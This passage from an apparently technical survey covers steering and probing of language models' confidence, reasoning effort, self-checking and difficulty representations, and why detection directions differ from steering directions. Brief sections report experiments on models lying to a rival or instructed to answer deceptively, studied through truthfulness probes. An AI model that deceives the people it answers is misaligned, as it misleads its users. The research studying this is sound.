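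For steering, the researchers asked the same questions with eleven notes encouraging higher or lower confidence. Within each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ones, so that the difficulty of the problem cancels out, and then averaged the results over questions. Steering with the resulting direction raised and lowered ratings smoothly. A direction computed only from mathematics problems also worked on general knowledge questions, and directions from the base models changed the ratings of the chat models built from them.

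They then combined reading and editing. For each problem, the accuracy probe estimated the model's chance of success before it began to answer. The researchers chose the steering strength that, on other problems, had produced a rating of about that size. They measured the result by expected calibration error, which groups problems by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. On mathematics problems, the average ratings and the errors, both on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

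| Model | Rating, steered down | Rating, unsteered | Rating, steered up | Calibration error, unsteered | Calibration error, adjusted for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 | 36.0 | 10.7 |

This large improvement shows that an editor can set a model's stated confidence fairly precisely. But the useful information came from the probe, so a developer could show the probe's estimate to the user directly without editing the model. Steering is needed only if the model itself has to state the number.

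The method uses separate runs for the rating and the solution, so adjusting one can't affect the other. Miao and Ungar chose this design because steering during a combined run made the model less accurate, and larger changes in its rating came with larger drops in accuracy. Their method steers every token the model generates, so in a combined run it also steers the solution.

### Changing confidence without changing the answer

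The least disruptive edit to confidence acts on a mechanism the model already uses. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied entropy neurons, which are in the last MLP block. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

After its last layer, a model normalizes the hidden state by dividing its numbers by their overall spread, then multiplies the result by a matrix that gives each token a score. Entropy neurons write along directions that this matrix maps almost to zero, so they add very little to any score directly. But they make the hidden state larger, so the normalization shrinks everything else in it. This moves all the scores closer together without changing their order.

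Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. The model turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, which gives 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If entropy neurons halve the scores to 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The first token is still the most likely, but the model is less confident in it.

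Stolfo and colleagues checked this explanation in GPT-2 Small by replacing a neuron's activation with its average while preventing the normalization from adjusting. Holding the normalization fixed made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons, but it removed most of the effect of some entropy neurons. They found similar neurons in five model families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

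Entropy neurons seem to protect a model against being confidently wrong. GPT-2 Small becomes very confident in its predictions when a passage repeats. When the researchers kept one entropy neuron from rising above its earlier average during the repetition, entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but greatly reduced the penalty when the model was confident in a wrong token.

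The confidence that entropy neurons adjust is different from the confidence that governs abstention. Shrinking all the scores equally leaves the same option most probable, so if a model always takes the most probable option, editing only its entropy neurons would barely affect whether it abstains. The steering that lowered Gemma's abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0% must have changed the options' relative scores.

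Editing a model's confidence changes how it rates its answers and whether it gives them, which contradicts any general claim that process states can only be read. The edits do not supply missing knowledge. An edit can make the model give an answer it was withholding or suppress one it held weakly, but no edit in these experiments reliably turned a wrong answer into a right one, and most confident errors remained. These results are all compatible with the narrower claim of Yuan and colleagues that editing an error signal does not repair reasoning.

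## Can the effort a model spends on a problem be edited?

Editing a model's effort might help it find an answer it doesn't have, whereas editing its confidence can't supply one. The model that multiplied 260 litres by 30 instead of 7 could have caught the mistake by checking its work, and an editor who made it check would not need to know the answer, 1,820.

Editing a model's effort could mean changing the length of its chain of thought, its representation of difficulty, or its mode of processing (recalling an answer, working one out or checking a result). An edit can change one of these without changing the others, and researchers often use one to measure another.

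An edit can raise accuracy without improving how the model reasons. Suppose a model fails 20 of 100 problems because it gets stuck repeating itself, and solves 65 of the other 80. If an edit only stops the repetition, and the model then solves 8 of the 20, accuracy rises from 65% to 73%, even though the model's reasoning on the other 80 problems is no better.

### Length before the first word

*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* tests whether the length of a model's reasoning is set before the reasoning starts. The main experiments used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, and four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 reasoning model by training them on R1's output. The researchers fitted a linear predictor to estimate the number of reasoning tokens from the hidden state at the marker that opens the chain of thought.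 On held-out mathematics problems, predictions from the deeper layers had a correlation above 0.8 with the actual lengths.

This doesn't prove that the model plans a length, because harder problems take longer and a representation of difficulty would predict length too. The direction used for steering has the same ambiguity. The problems came in five levels of difficulty, and the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for the easiest level from the average for each of the other four. The resulting vectors pointed almost the same way, with cosines around 0.99, and had larger magnitudes for harder levels. The paper treats the average of these vectors as a plan for length, but it is a difficulty direction by construction.

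Adding this direction at every layer and token did change how long the models reasoned. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens and the accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Strength −0.2 | No steering | Strength +0.1 | Strength +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B | 1,022 tokens, 5.7% | 6,998 tokens, 33.9% | 7,876 tokens, 40.2% | 8,380 tokens, 40.3% |
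| Distilled 14B | 886 tokens, 15.4% | 6,366 tokens, 50.8% | 5,927 tokens, 51.6% | 5,137 tokens, 50.2% |
| Distilled 32B | 266 tokens, 17.4% | 5,881 tokens, 55.8% | 6,810 tokens, 59.8% | 7,274 tokens, 54.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 tokens, 48.4% | 8,088 tokens, 60.6% | 8,763 tokens, 60.2% | 9,863 tokens, 55.9% |

The 7B model gained 6 points of accuracy from 20% more tokens. The distilled 32B model improved at the lower positive strength but lost the gain at the higher one, while QwQ-32B reasoned for longer and did worse. In the 14B model, the edit that should have lengthened the reasoning shortened it by 19%, so the direction doesn't reliably control length in every model.

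At a strength of −0.2, the three distilled models scored between 6% and 17% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options. A model that only reasoned less should do no worse than guessing, so many of these responses probably contained no usable answer. If so, the drop in accuracy overstates the value of the missing reasoning.

The same edit can also help by shortening the output. On a test that asks what a program will output, the 1.5B distilled model answered 8.7% of questions correctly, using 4,682 reasoning tokens on average. Steering it down to 1,972 tokens raised accuracy to 26.3%, and steering it up to 10,482 lowered accuracy to 0.8%. The researchers found that in long responses the model tended to forget the instructions or reach the length limit before answering. On the same test, however, steering the 32B distilled model up from an average of 1,202 tokens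 to 2,917 raised its accuracy from 79.5% to 93.6%.

The best evidence that longer reasoning helped comes from the AIME 2024 competition, where positive steering raised the 14B model's accuracy from 61.3% to 67.1%, or 14 more correct attempts out of 240 (eight attempts at each of 30 problems). All five models improved on AIME, but none gained more than 0.7 points on the 500 problems of MATH-500.

Steering may work by changing how readily the model stops reasoning. Positive steering strengths lowered the score of the token that ends the chain of thought, and negative strengths raised it. To test whether this alone explains the effect, the researchers left the hidden states unchanged and multiplied that token's score by a constant. Doubling the score in the 7B model cut reasoning on MATH-500 from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the final answer grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and accuracy fell from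 92% to 56%. When they multiplied the score by 0.8, the model got no answers right.

The paper concludes that the stopping score changes because of planning and does not cause it. But multiplying one score by a constant throughout a run is a crude edit, and we can learn little from its failure about how steering works. A better test would hold the stopping score at its normal value during steering and check whether the reasoning still changed, much as Stolfo and colleagues froze the normalization to study entropy neurons. The paper also reports that steering raised the score for "Wait", a word that often introduces a recheck, but by less than one ten-millionth.

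### Removing short reasoning from the weights

In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) built a steering direction based on the length of a model's reasoning. They ran three distilled DeepSeek models on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, averaged the hidden states over chains of thought longer than 1,000 tokens, and subtracted the average for those under 100. Steering towards shorter reasoning lowered accuracy in all three models. On GSM8K, steering towards longer reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points in the 8B model and lowered it by about as much in the 1.5B model. On the hardest MATH problems, longer reasoning brought no consistent gain.

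They then made the edit permanent. For each attention head, they measured how far its average output during short reasoning pointed towards "short", and selected the top 2% of heads. If v is the length direction with length one, and W is the matrix through which a head writes to the residual stream, the edit is

W' = W·(I − v·vᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. The head can then no longer write anything along v, but everything else it writes stays the same. The edit affects about 0.1% of the model's parameters.

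These are the accuracies before and after the edit, averaged over ten runs:

| Test | 1.5B model | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.2% → 83.3% | 82.3% → 89.0% | 90.8% → 93.5% |
| Elementary mathematics, multiple choice | 68.5% → 86.2% | 96.0% → 96.1% | 95.1% → 96.5% |
| MATH, easiest level | 93.0% → 93.9% | 93.5% → 94.1% | 96.3% → 96.5% |
| MATH, hardest level | 75.5% → 74.9% | 85.5% → 85.9% | 90.3% → 91.2% |
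| MATH-500 | 82.2% → 82.7% | 87.3% → 87.6% | 91.5% → 91.8% |
| Change in average reasoning length | −6.7% | +3.6% | +3.5% |

The average gain is 2.4 points, but the largest gain, for the 1.5B model on the multiple-choice test, has little to do with reasoning. The unedited model sometimes wrote its answer directly instead of choosing an option, and the edited model followed the format more reliably. Without this result, the average gain falls to 1.3 points.

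The improvement on GSM8K is harder to dismiss because it appeared in all three models, and Sun and colleagues give examples in which the reasoning itself changed. In one problem, there are three curling teams of four players, and each player shakes hands three times with every opponent and once with every teammate. The unedited model answered 306 because it counted each handshake between teams twice. The edited model also began with a mistake, but it identified the mistake, tried several ways of counting and reached the right answer, 162.

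The edit helped most where reasoning had been shortest. Among the shortest 5% of the 8B model's responses on the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 95.6%. But the edit changes which responses are shortest, so the two figures cover different sets of responses. A 17-point gain in 5% of responses would add 0.85 points to overall accuracy, which rose by only 0.42 points. Accuracy on the other 95% must therefore have fallen slightly, so some errors may just have moved to longer responses.

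The amount of extra text was also small, with the 8B model's shortest GSM8K responses growing from 73 tokens to 93. This suggests that the content of the responses mattered more than their length. An example of steering supports this. When the model was steered towards "short" and asked what percentage of a dance class takes hip-hop, it used its chain of thought to list the steps it should take and did the arithmetic only in the final answer. A direction built from length can thus also change how the model reasons, in this case from calculating to outlining.

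### Doubt, backtracking and self-checking

Researchers can also edit particular behaviors that make reasoning longer. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the chains of thought that distilled DeepSeek models wrote for 500 varied tasks. In a sample answer to one of these tasks, a riddle, "That might be a stretch, though" counts as expressed uncertainty, while a sentence that begins with "Wait" and tries a new idea counts as backtracking.

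Researchers computed a vector for each behaviour by subtracting the average hidden state over all tasks from the average over passages labelled with that behaviour, including the token just before each passage. They then used the vectors to steer three models on 50 new tasks. Adding the vectors made the models backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples more often, and subtracting them had the opposite effect.

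This is good evidence that researchers can control what a model does while it reasons. Venhoff and colleagues measured how often the behaviours occurred, not whether the answers were right, so their results don't show that the control is useful. The labels also describe only the text a model writes. A model that writes "maybe" more often has not necessarily become less confident in its answer, and one that writes "Wait" may not find a mistake.

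Checking is easier to study closely in a simpler task. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3B Qwen model on Countdown, a number game much like ChainSearch. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries combinations one after another and writes a verdict on each. It marks 40 + 14 + 20 as "not 28", and it stops after marking 40 × 14 / 20 as "this works".

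A linear probe could usually detect, just before each verdict, whether the attempt had succeeded. Adding the probe's directions to the hidden states could make the model declare success when it had failed, or failure when it had succeeded. The signal therefore controls whether the model keeps searching. The researchers describe these steering results only through examples, but they tested the mechanism behind the signal on 300 problems that the model had originally solved.

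When the model reaches the right result, 33 of its 576 attention heads attend to the target number. Switching off all 33, or just three of them, made the model reject its correct solutions almost every time and keep searching indefinitely. Because it could no longer detect when it was finished, its output became much longer without any better reasoning.

Self-checking is less concentrated in a general reasoning model. In a 14B distilled DeepSeek model also playing Countdown, Lee and colleagues had to switch off 351 of 1,920 heads for a comparable effect. Even then, the model usually rejected the correct solution but soon corrected itself, writing that the result did match the target. Countdown is also unusually easy to check, since the model only has to compare its result with a number in the prompt. Proofs and word problems provide no such target. These edits show that checking depends on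 identifiable parts of a model, but improving a faulty part is harder than switching off a working one.

### How hard the problem seems

People usually work more carefully on a problem they think is hard, and a model might do the same. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* first checks whether models represent difficulty as people experience it. The researchers trained probes to predict the difficulty of American Mathematics Competitions problems, scored by how well human contestants did on them. In the best model, which has 70 billion parameters, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.88. It reached only 0.58 for school problems scored by the success rates of other language models.

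Even a model with half a billion parameters scored 0.82 on the competition problems, although it could presumably solve few of the hard ones. Much of the signal may therefore come from a problem's topic and wording. A model can represent that a problem looks hard without having estimated its own chances of solving it.

The researchers then steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the probe's direction on MATH-500. Steering towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy, while steering towards "easy" raised it on problems of every predicted difficulty.

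The paper's main example suggests why. The task is to find how many positive numbers there are if their sum is 96, the sum of their squares is 144 and the sum of their cubes is 216. These sums are possible only if every number is 1.5, so there are 64 of them. Without steering, the model repeated the fragment "legitim" until it reached the length limit. When steered strongly towards "easy", it wrote a short solution with some Python code and answered 64.

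On most questions, steering towards "easy" made responses shorter and more likely to contain code. The unsteered model can't have broken down on most questions, since it solved 64.7% of MATH-500 in another of the paper's experiments. But if it got stuck in loops on a fraction of the remaining third, preventing those loops would be enough to produce a sizeable gain, as in the example of the model that gets stuck on 20 problems. To show that the reasoning improved, the researchers would have to compare accuracy with and without steering on the problems where the unsteered model finished normally. They tested steering in only this model and say its effects may not carry over to others.

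Moving a model towards "easy" along either difficulty direction shortened its output, but the effect on accuracy differed. Answers usually got worse in the experiments on reasoning strength, whereas they improved in the small mathematics model. This is probably because the small model had been repeating itself, while the others still needed the extra tokens to work out the answer.

Difficulty could also affect how the hidden states change during reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* treats the states at successive tokens as points along a path and measures its directness:

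directness = distance from the first state to the last / total length of the path

A straight path has a directness of 1 at any length, but a random walk becomes less direct as it gets longer. After N equal steps, it is typically about √N steps from where it began, so its directness is about 1/√N, or 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. Harder problems lead to longer chains of thought, so their paths will look more wandering simply because they are longer.

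When the researchers removed the part of directness that could be predicted from length, the median correlation between difficulty and directness in six reasoning models went from −0.73 to +0.41 on competitive programming problems. In comparable models without reasoning training, the corrected correlation was close to zero. The difference between the two kinds of model was small in mathematics and almost disappeared on logic puzzles. The size of the effect also depends on the method used to correct for length, and two of the alternative methods ranked the models quite differently. Still, on programming problems the path seems to change with difficulty in a way that length doesn't explain.

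The direction that a probe reads as difficulty does not appear to control the shape of the path. Editing along it did not change the path in proportion to the strength of the edit. On programming problems, difficulty was also no easier to read from reasoning models than from the others, although the reasoning models' paths responded to it more. The negative result for shape does not rule out an effect on length, which the hard-minus-easy direction clearly had in the reasoning-strength experiments.

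### Reasoning that the model does not use

Two models can write equally long answers to the same problem, one by working out the solution and the other by recalling it. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that steering can shift models between recall and reasoning. Such an edit could improve an answer without making it longer, but it could also hurt performance on a question that only requires a remembered fact.

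A model can also write out a step without using it to reach its answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a direction that influences whether the model uses the step. If a model writes a correct check but doesn't use it, steering along such a direction could make the model use the check to correct its answer. The same edit would do harm if the written step were wrong.

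Models often check their work without changing the answer. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) examined 1,000 chains of thought from a 1.7B Qwen3 model and made the model answer just before each paragraph of doubt. The answer was already right in 42.6% of cases, and in 97% of those the check left it unchanged. About four in ten checks therefore only confirmed a right answer, and VERS tries to save the tokens they use.

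The method is unusual because it edits a description of the hidden state in words. It relies on a pair of trained models. One turns a hidden state into a short text, and the other turns a text back into a hidden state. Vitenko applied them at 35 points in a single chain of thought where the model was about to express doubt:

1. The first model describes the hidden state. The last paragraph of the description predicts what comes next, for example "Or perhaps I made a miscalculation?"
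2. Vitenko replaces that paragraph with a prediction that the solution continues, using the same wording each time.
3. The second model converts both the original and the edited description into hidden states, and the difference between them gives a vector.
4. The average of the 35 vectors, each scaled to length one, gives a single direction N, which is also scaled to length one.

When the model works on a new problem, VERS adds this direction at each paragraph break after the first 256 tokens:

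h' = h + a·‖h‖·N

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state. In the 1.7B model a = 1, so the added vector is as long as the state. No description is needed at this stage.

VERS cut tokens by 45.8% on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, and accuracy fell by 0.82 points, or about 11 problems. On MATH-500, it cut tokens by 31.3% and accuracy fell by 3.05 points, which exceeded the 2-point limit Vitenko had set in advance. With its strength tuned for each model, the direction also cut tokens by 30% to 35% on other MATH problems in larger Qwen3 models, including one with 235 billion parameters.

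It is less clear whether the descriptions matter. The second model reconstructs hidden states from reasoning much less accurately than those from ordinary text, and Vitenko did not test whether generic sentences would have produced an equally good direction. Counting words that express doubt can also mislead. At full strength on hard problems, the 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of attempts, and a search for English words such as "Wait" would miss any checks written in Chinese.

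Some of the doubts used to build the direction were useful. At one of the 35 points, the model had calculated an area of 624 although the given area was 288, and the doubt that followed exposed the mistake. The edit replaced that doubt with a prediction that the solution would continue. On competition problems, where such mistakes are more likely, VERS lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points in models of every size.

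Ideally, an editor would suppress only the useless checks. A probe at a paragraph break could predict whether a check was about to correct a wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.84, so the hidden states contain some of the information this requires. But neither of the two selective versions Vitenko tried balanced tokens and accuracy better than the fixed direction.

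## Why is the best direction for detecting a state not the best for changing it?

In several of the experiments so far, researchers edited a direction because a probe along it predicted well. Yuan and colleagues, for example, subtracted the weight vector of their error probe, and accuracy barely changed. Such a failure might mean that the model doesn't use the property, but it can also happen when the model does use it, because the direction that best separates two groups of hidden states is usually not the direction in which their averages differ.

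### A good detector cancels noise

Suppose hidden states fall into two classes, such as those from runs that end in an error and those from runs that don't. Let d be the difference between the class means, and let S be the covariance matrix within each class, assumed equal for both. The diagonal of S shows how much each number in the hidden state varies within a class, and the other entries show how much pairs of numbers vary together.

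A probe with weights w gives the two classes average scores that differ by w·d. Within a class, its scores have a variance of wᵀSw. The gap between the classes, in standard deviations, is therefore

separation = w·d / √(wᵀSw)

To find the weights that make this as large as possible, we set the derivative of its square to zero, which gives

S·w = c·d, where c = wᵀSw / (w·d)

Here c is a single number, and rescaling w doesn't change how the probe ranks cases, so we can drop it:

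w = S⁻¹d

This is the Fisher discriminant. If both classes follow normal distributions, no other score has a higher AUROC. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove that logistic regression, a common way to train probes, finds the same direction when the classes share a covariance matrix and the data are unlimited.

A hidden state with only two numbers shows how w and d come apart. Suppose that the classes differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second, so d = (1, 0). Both numbers have a variance of 1 within each class, and their correlation is 0.9. Then

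S⁻¹d = (1, −0.9) / 0.19

which points about 42 degrees away from d. The second number is useless by itself because its average is the same in both classes. But it shares most of its noise with the first number, so subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first cuts the variance of the score from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the gap between the classes at 1. The separation rises from 1 to 2.29 standard deviations, and the AUROC, which is Φ(separation/√2), rises from 0.76 to 0.95. Noise-cancelling microphones work in a similar way, using one microphone that picks up speech and traffic and another that picks up only the traffic.

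Suppose the model's later layers use only the first number. A push of length one along d raises that number by 1. A push of the same length along w raises it by only 0.74 and also lowers the irrelevant second number by 0.67. But the probe's score rises by 1.35 with the push along w and by only 1 with the push along d, so a researcher who used the probe to check the edit would prefer the push along w, even though it is the worse edit.

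The detector is w = S⁻¹d, so multiplying it by S gives back the mean difference d. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) points to an earlier version of this problem in neuroimaging, where a decoder can give a large weight to a channel that carries no signal.

### Early evidence from truthfulness

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found in *Inference-Time Intervention* that mean differences steered better than probe weights. They shifted the outputs of a limited number of attention heads in a LLaMA model to make its answers more truthful. Their score combined truthfulness with informativeness, so the model could not do well by declining every question. The model scored 30.5 without steering, 31.2 with a random direction, 34.8 with the probe weights and 42.3 with the mean difference.

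This comparison probably overstates the advantage of the mean difference, which also disturbed the model more. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far an edit shifts the probabilities of the next token, was 0.27 for the mean difference and 0.06 for the probe weights. For small edits, KL divergence grows with the square of the strength, so a push along the probe weights about twice as strong would have disturbed the model as much as the mean difference did. If the gain had grown in proportion, it would have been about 9 points instead of 4, compared with 12 for the mean difference.

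Marks and Tegmark asked Llama 2 models whether statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" were true or false. They then moved the hidden states along directions computed from other datasets. In the table, 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse.

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
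|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities, probe weights | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Statements about cities, mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Likely and unlikely text, probe weights | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text, mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the mean difference from the city statements worked far better than the probe weights for changing the state, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model, most of this gap disappeared.

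Part of the gap in the smaller model may come from how Marks and Tegmark set the strength of the push. They scaled each direction until the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one. In the two-number example, this gives a push of (0.55, −0.50), which changes the probe's score completely but moves the first number only 55% of the way. In general, this share equals the squared cosine of the angle between w and d, so it is only 12% at 70 degrees.

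Surprisingly, the direction in the last row of the table changed the model's judgements of truth, even though it was computed from likely and unlikely text. It may have worked because true Spanish statements are also much more likely to appear as text than false ones (truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95). An edit can therefore produce the intended answers by changing something other than the property it is named after.

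### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker avoided the problem of unequal strength by comparing directions at the same side effect. They also tested a whole range of directions between the detector and the mean difference:

w(λ) = (S + λI)⁻¹d, rescaled to length one

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that the researcher chooses. When λ is small, the result is close to the Fisher discriminant. When λ is large, it swamps S and leaves the mean difference. In the two-number example, the range looks like this:

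| λ | Direction, before rescaling | Angle from d | AUROC | Effect of a unit push on the first number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 42° | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 24° | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment in the same Llama, Qwen and Gemma models they used in their abstention experiment. They measured the side effect as the average KL divergence on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, and measured each direction's steering effect at the same small KL divergence. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how strongly the model preferred the true answer to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive words after "Overall, the experience was".

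Detection worked best when λ was near the average variance of the hidden state's numbers, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Using the mean difference as the direction lowered the AUROC to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. The best λ was larger for steering than for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best direction for detection had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference.

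The sentiment results depended partly on whether the probes and the steering prompts used the same text. At first, the probes read up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. Sentiment then looked like a partial exception, because the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. When the researchers used the same text for both, the direction at the average variance had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect, and the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The mean difference is thus not always the best direction for steering, but the best steering direction is usually closer to the mean difference than the best detector is.

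The angle between the best detectors and the mean difference, roughly 63 to 76 degrees, explains much of this result. If only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour, pushing along the truthfulness detectors should have had 38% of the mean difference's effect in Llama and 33% in Qwen and Gemma. The measured values were 21% in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. The prediction is fairly close for Llama and Qwen but much too low for Gemma, where the mean difference contains a large component that helps with neither detection nor steering.

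Detection and steering also differ in how well they transfer between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps from one model's hidden states to another's. To transfer a steering direction, they passed it through the map from the old model to the new one. To transfer a probe, they in effect translated the new model's hidden states into the old model's space and applied the old probe. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the new model's own above-chance AUROC. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this share was smaller than the probe's.

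AUROC overstates how much the probes kept because it changes little near its maximum. The probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation between classes, which was still a larger share than steering kept in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the loss in steering. The 12 comparisons are not independent because they involve only three models.

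### Noise in directions that barely vary

The Fisher discriminant assumes that we know the covariance matrix exactly. A real probe has to learn from a limited sample, and Emneby and colleagues show that this can make the gap much worse. They study probes that predict a number by linear regression. Along each independent axis of variation in the hidden states, such a probe has the weight

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

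where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights, which is zero in ordinary regression. In any finite sample, even an axis unrelated to the target will have a small covariance with it by chance. Dividing by a tiny variance turns that accident into a large weight. With 8,000 examples and a target whose standard deviation is 1, chance alone gives a typical weight of 0.011 to an unrelated axis with a standard deviation of 1, but 1.1 to one with a standard deviation of 0.01. The penalty prevents this by keeping the denominator from becoming too small.

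Emneby and colleagues tested the consequences in Llama 2 7B, using the birth years of 8,000 people. The prompt gave a name followed by "was born in 19", and the model supplied the digit for the decade. For each edit, they replaced the component of the hidden state along a direction with the value from another person. If the direction controls birth year, the prediction should move to the other person's decade.

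Swapping along the ordinary probe's direction left the mean squared error against the other person's decade at 13.7, the same as without an edit. Swapping along the best penalized probe's direction lowered it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction optimized directly for the swap. The ordinary probe fitted the birth years much better, though, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.25 for the penalized probe.

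In this experiment, the standard check of testing probes on people they had not seen would have revealed the problem, because the ordinary probe did worse than the penalized one. The same check failed in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. The ordinary probe was more accurate even on new sequences, yet edits along its direction had almost no effect, so accuracy on new data is not enough to show that a direction is useful for editing. The researchers chose the penalty by testing which value steered best, which gave the penalized probe some advantage.

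### Information that doesn't drive the output

A better direction can't help if the model doesn't use the information. Later layers may not read it at the edited location, as with the token after the line break in the confidence experiments of Kumaran and colleagues. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports something similar in a network that solves Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles. Probes could read many properties of a puzzle from the network's activations, but removing the probes' directions had about as little effect as removing random ones. Replacing whole states had a much larger effect, so the activations did matter.

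An edit can also be too small to reveal whether the model uses the information. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly in a setting where the model never answered a rival truthfully. Steering along the probe's direction, with edits of up to 8.6% of the hidden state's typical length, had no consistent effect. But because the rate of truthful answers started at zero, the experiment could only have detected an increase, and it would have missed a modest change in the model's preference for lying.

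Information can also be a by-product of whatever causes the behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls representations "epiphenomenal" if they are present in a model's activations but have no causal connection to its outputs. In the milk problem, for example, the wrong multiplication could have caused both the wrong answer and the error signal. In that case, removing the signal afterwards would not correct the answer. Later layers might still use the signal for something else, such as rating confidence, so the same edit could change the rating but not the answer.

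When two tokens carry the same information, removing it from one has little effect, even if the model normally uses that token, because the model can still get the information from the other. Kumaran and colleagues found this for error detection.

A probe can combine information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma 2 9B and broke its direction down into the features of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that Ferrando and colleagues used to find the "known" and "unknown" directions. They ranked the features in two ways, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how much the model's choice between "True" and "False" was sensitive to it. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

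The model was instructed to answer deceptively. Removing 16 features that ranked highly both for the probe and for influence on the output changed 13% of its answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, although these had the largest effect on the probe's score. Removing random features changed 1%. Features selected for their influence on the output should change it, but the low overlap between the two rankings shows that the probe's weights identify these features poorly. The edits also didn't make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", regardless of the facts.

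Sometimes a direction fails to change a state because the probe behind it detects that state poorly. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares three models' directions for capitulation. Removing the directions with detection scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the first was clearly better than chance. Removing the third, which scored 0.778, made the model change its answer 4.8 percentage points less often. Three models are too few to establish a threshold. But Yuan and colleagues' probes were also weak at comparing attempts at the same problem, so it would not be surprising if edits based on them were weak too.

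### Does the model need the property?

Steering tests whether adding a property changes behaviour. To test whether a model needs the property, researchers can erase it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties such as parts of speech from a model's hidden states and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) explains that the test needs two controls. Removing the property should reduce performance more than removing the same amount of random information, and giving the property back explicitly should restore most of the performance.

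The choice of direction also matters when removing information. In the two-number example, removing the component along the best detector, (1, −0.9), leaves enough information for another probe to reach an AUROC of 0.63. Removing the component along d leaves only the second number, which has the same distribution in both classes, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. The original method had to train a probe, remove its direction and repeat, which could also remove unrelated information. To limit this damage, the 2025 paper proposes removing the mean difference or using LEACE, a more precise method of erasing a property.

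An erasure test must measure the model's behaviour, because erasing a property stops a probe from reading it. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied whether hidden states show that an answer is correct, using 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. In the five models they tested for erasure, removing the correctness direction lowered a probe's AUROC to near chance, between 0.48 and 0.51. They call the direction necessary, but this result shows only that it is necessary for detection, since the models might have answered just as well without it.

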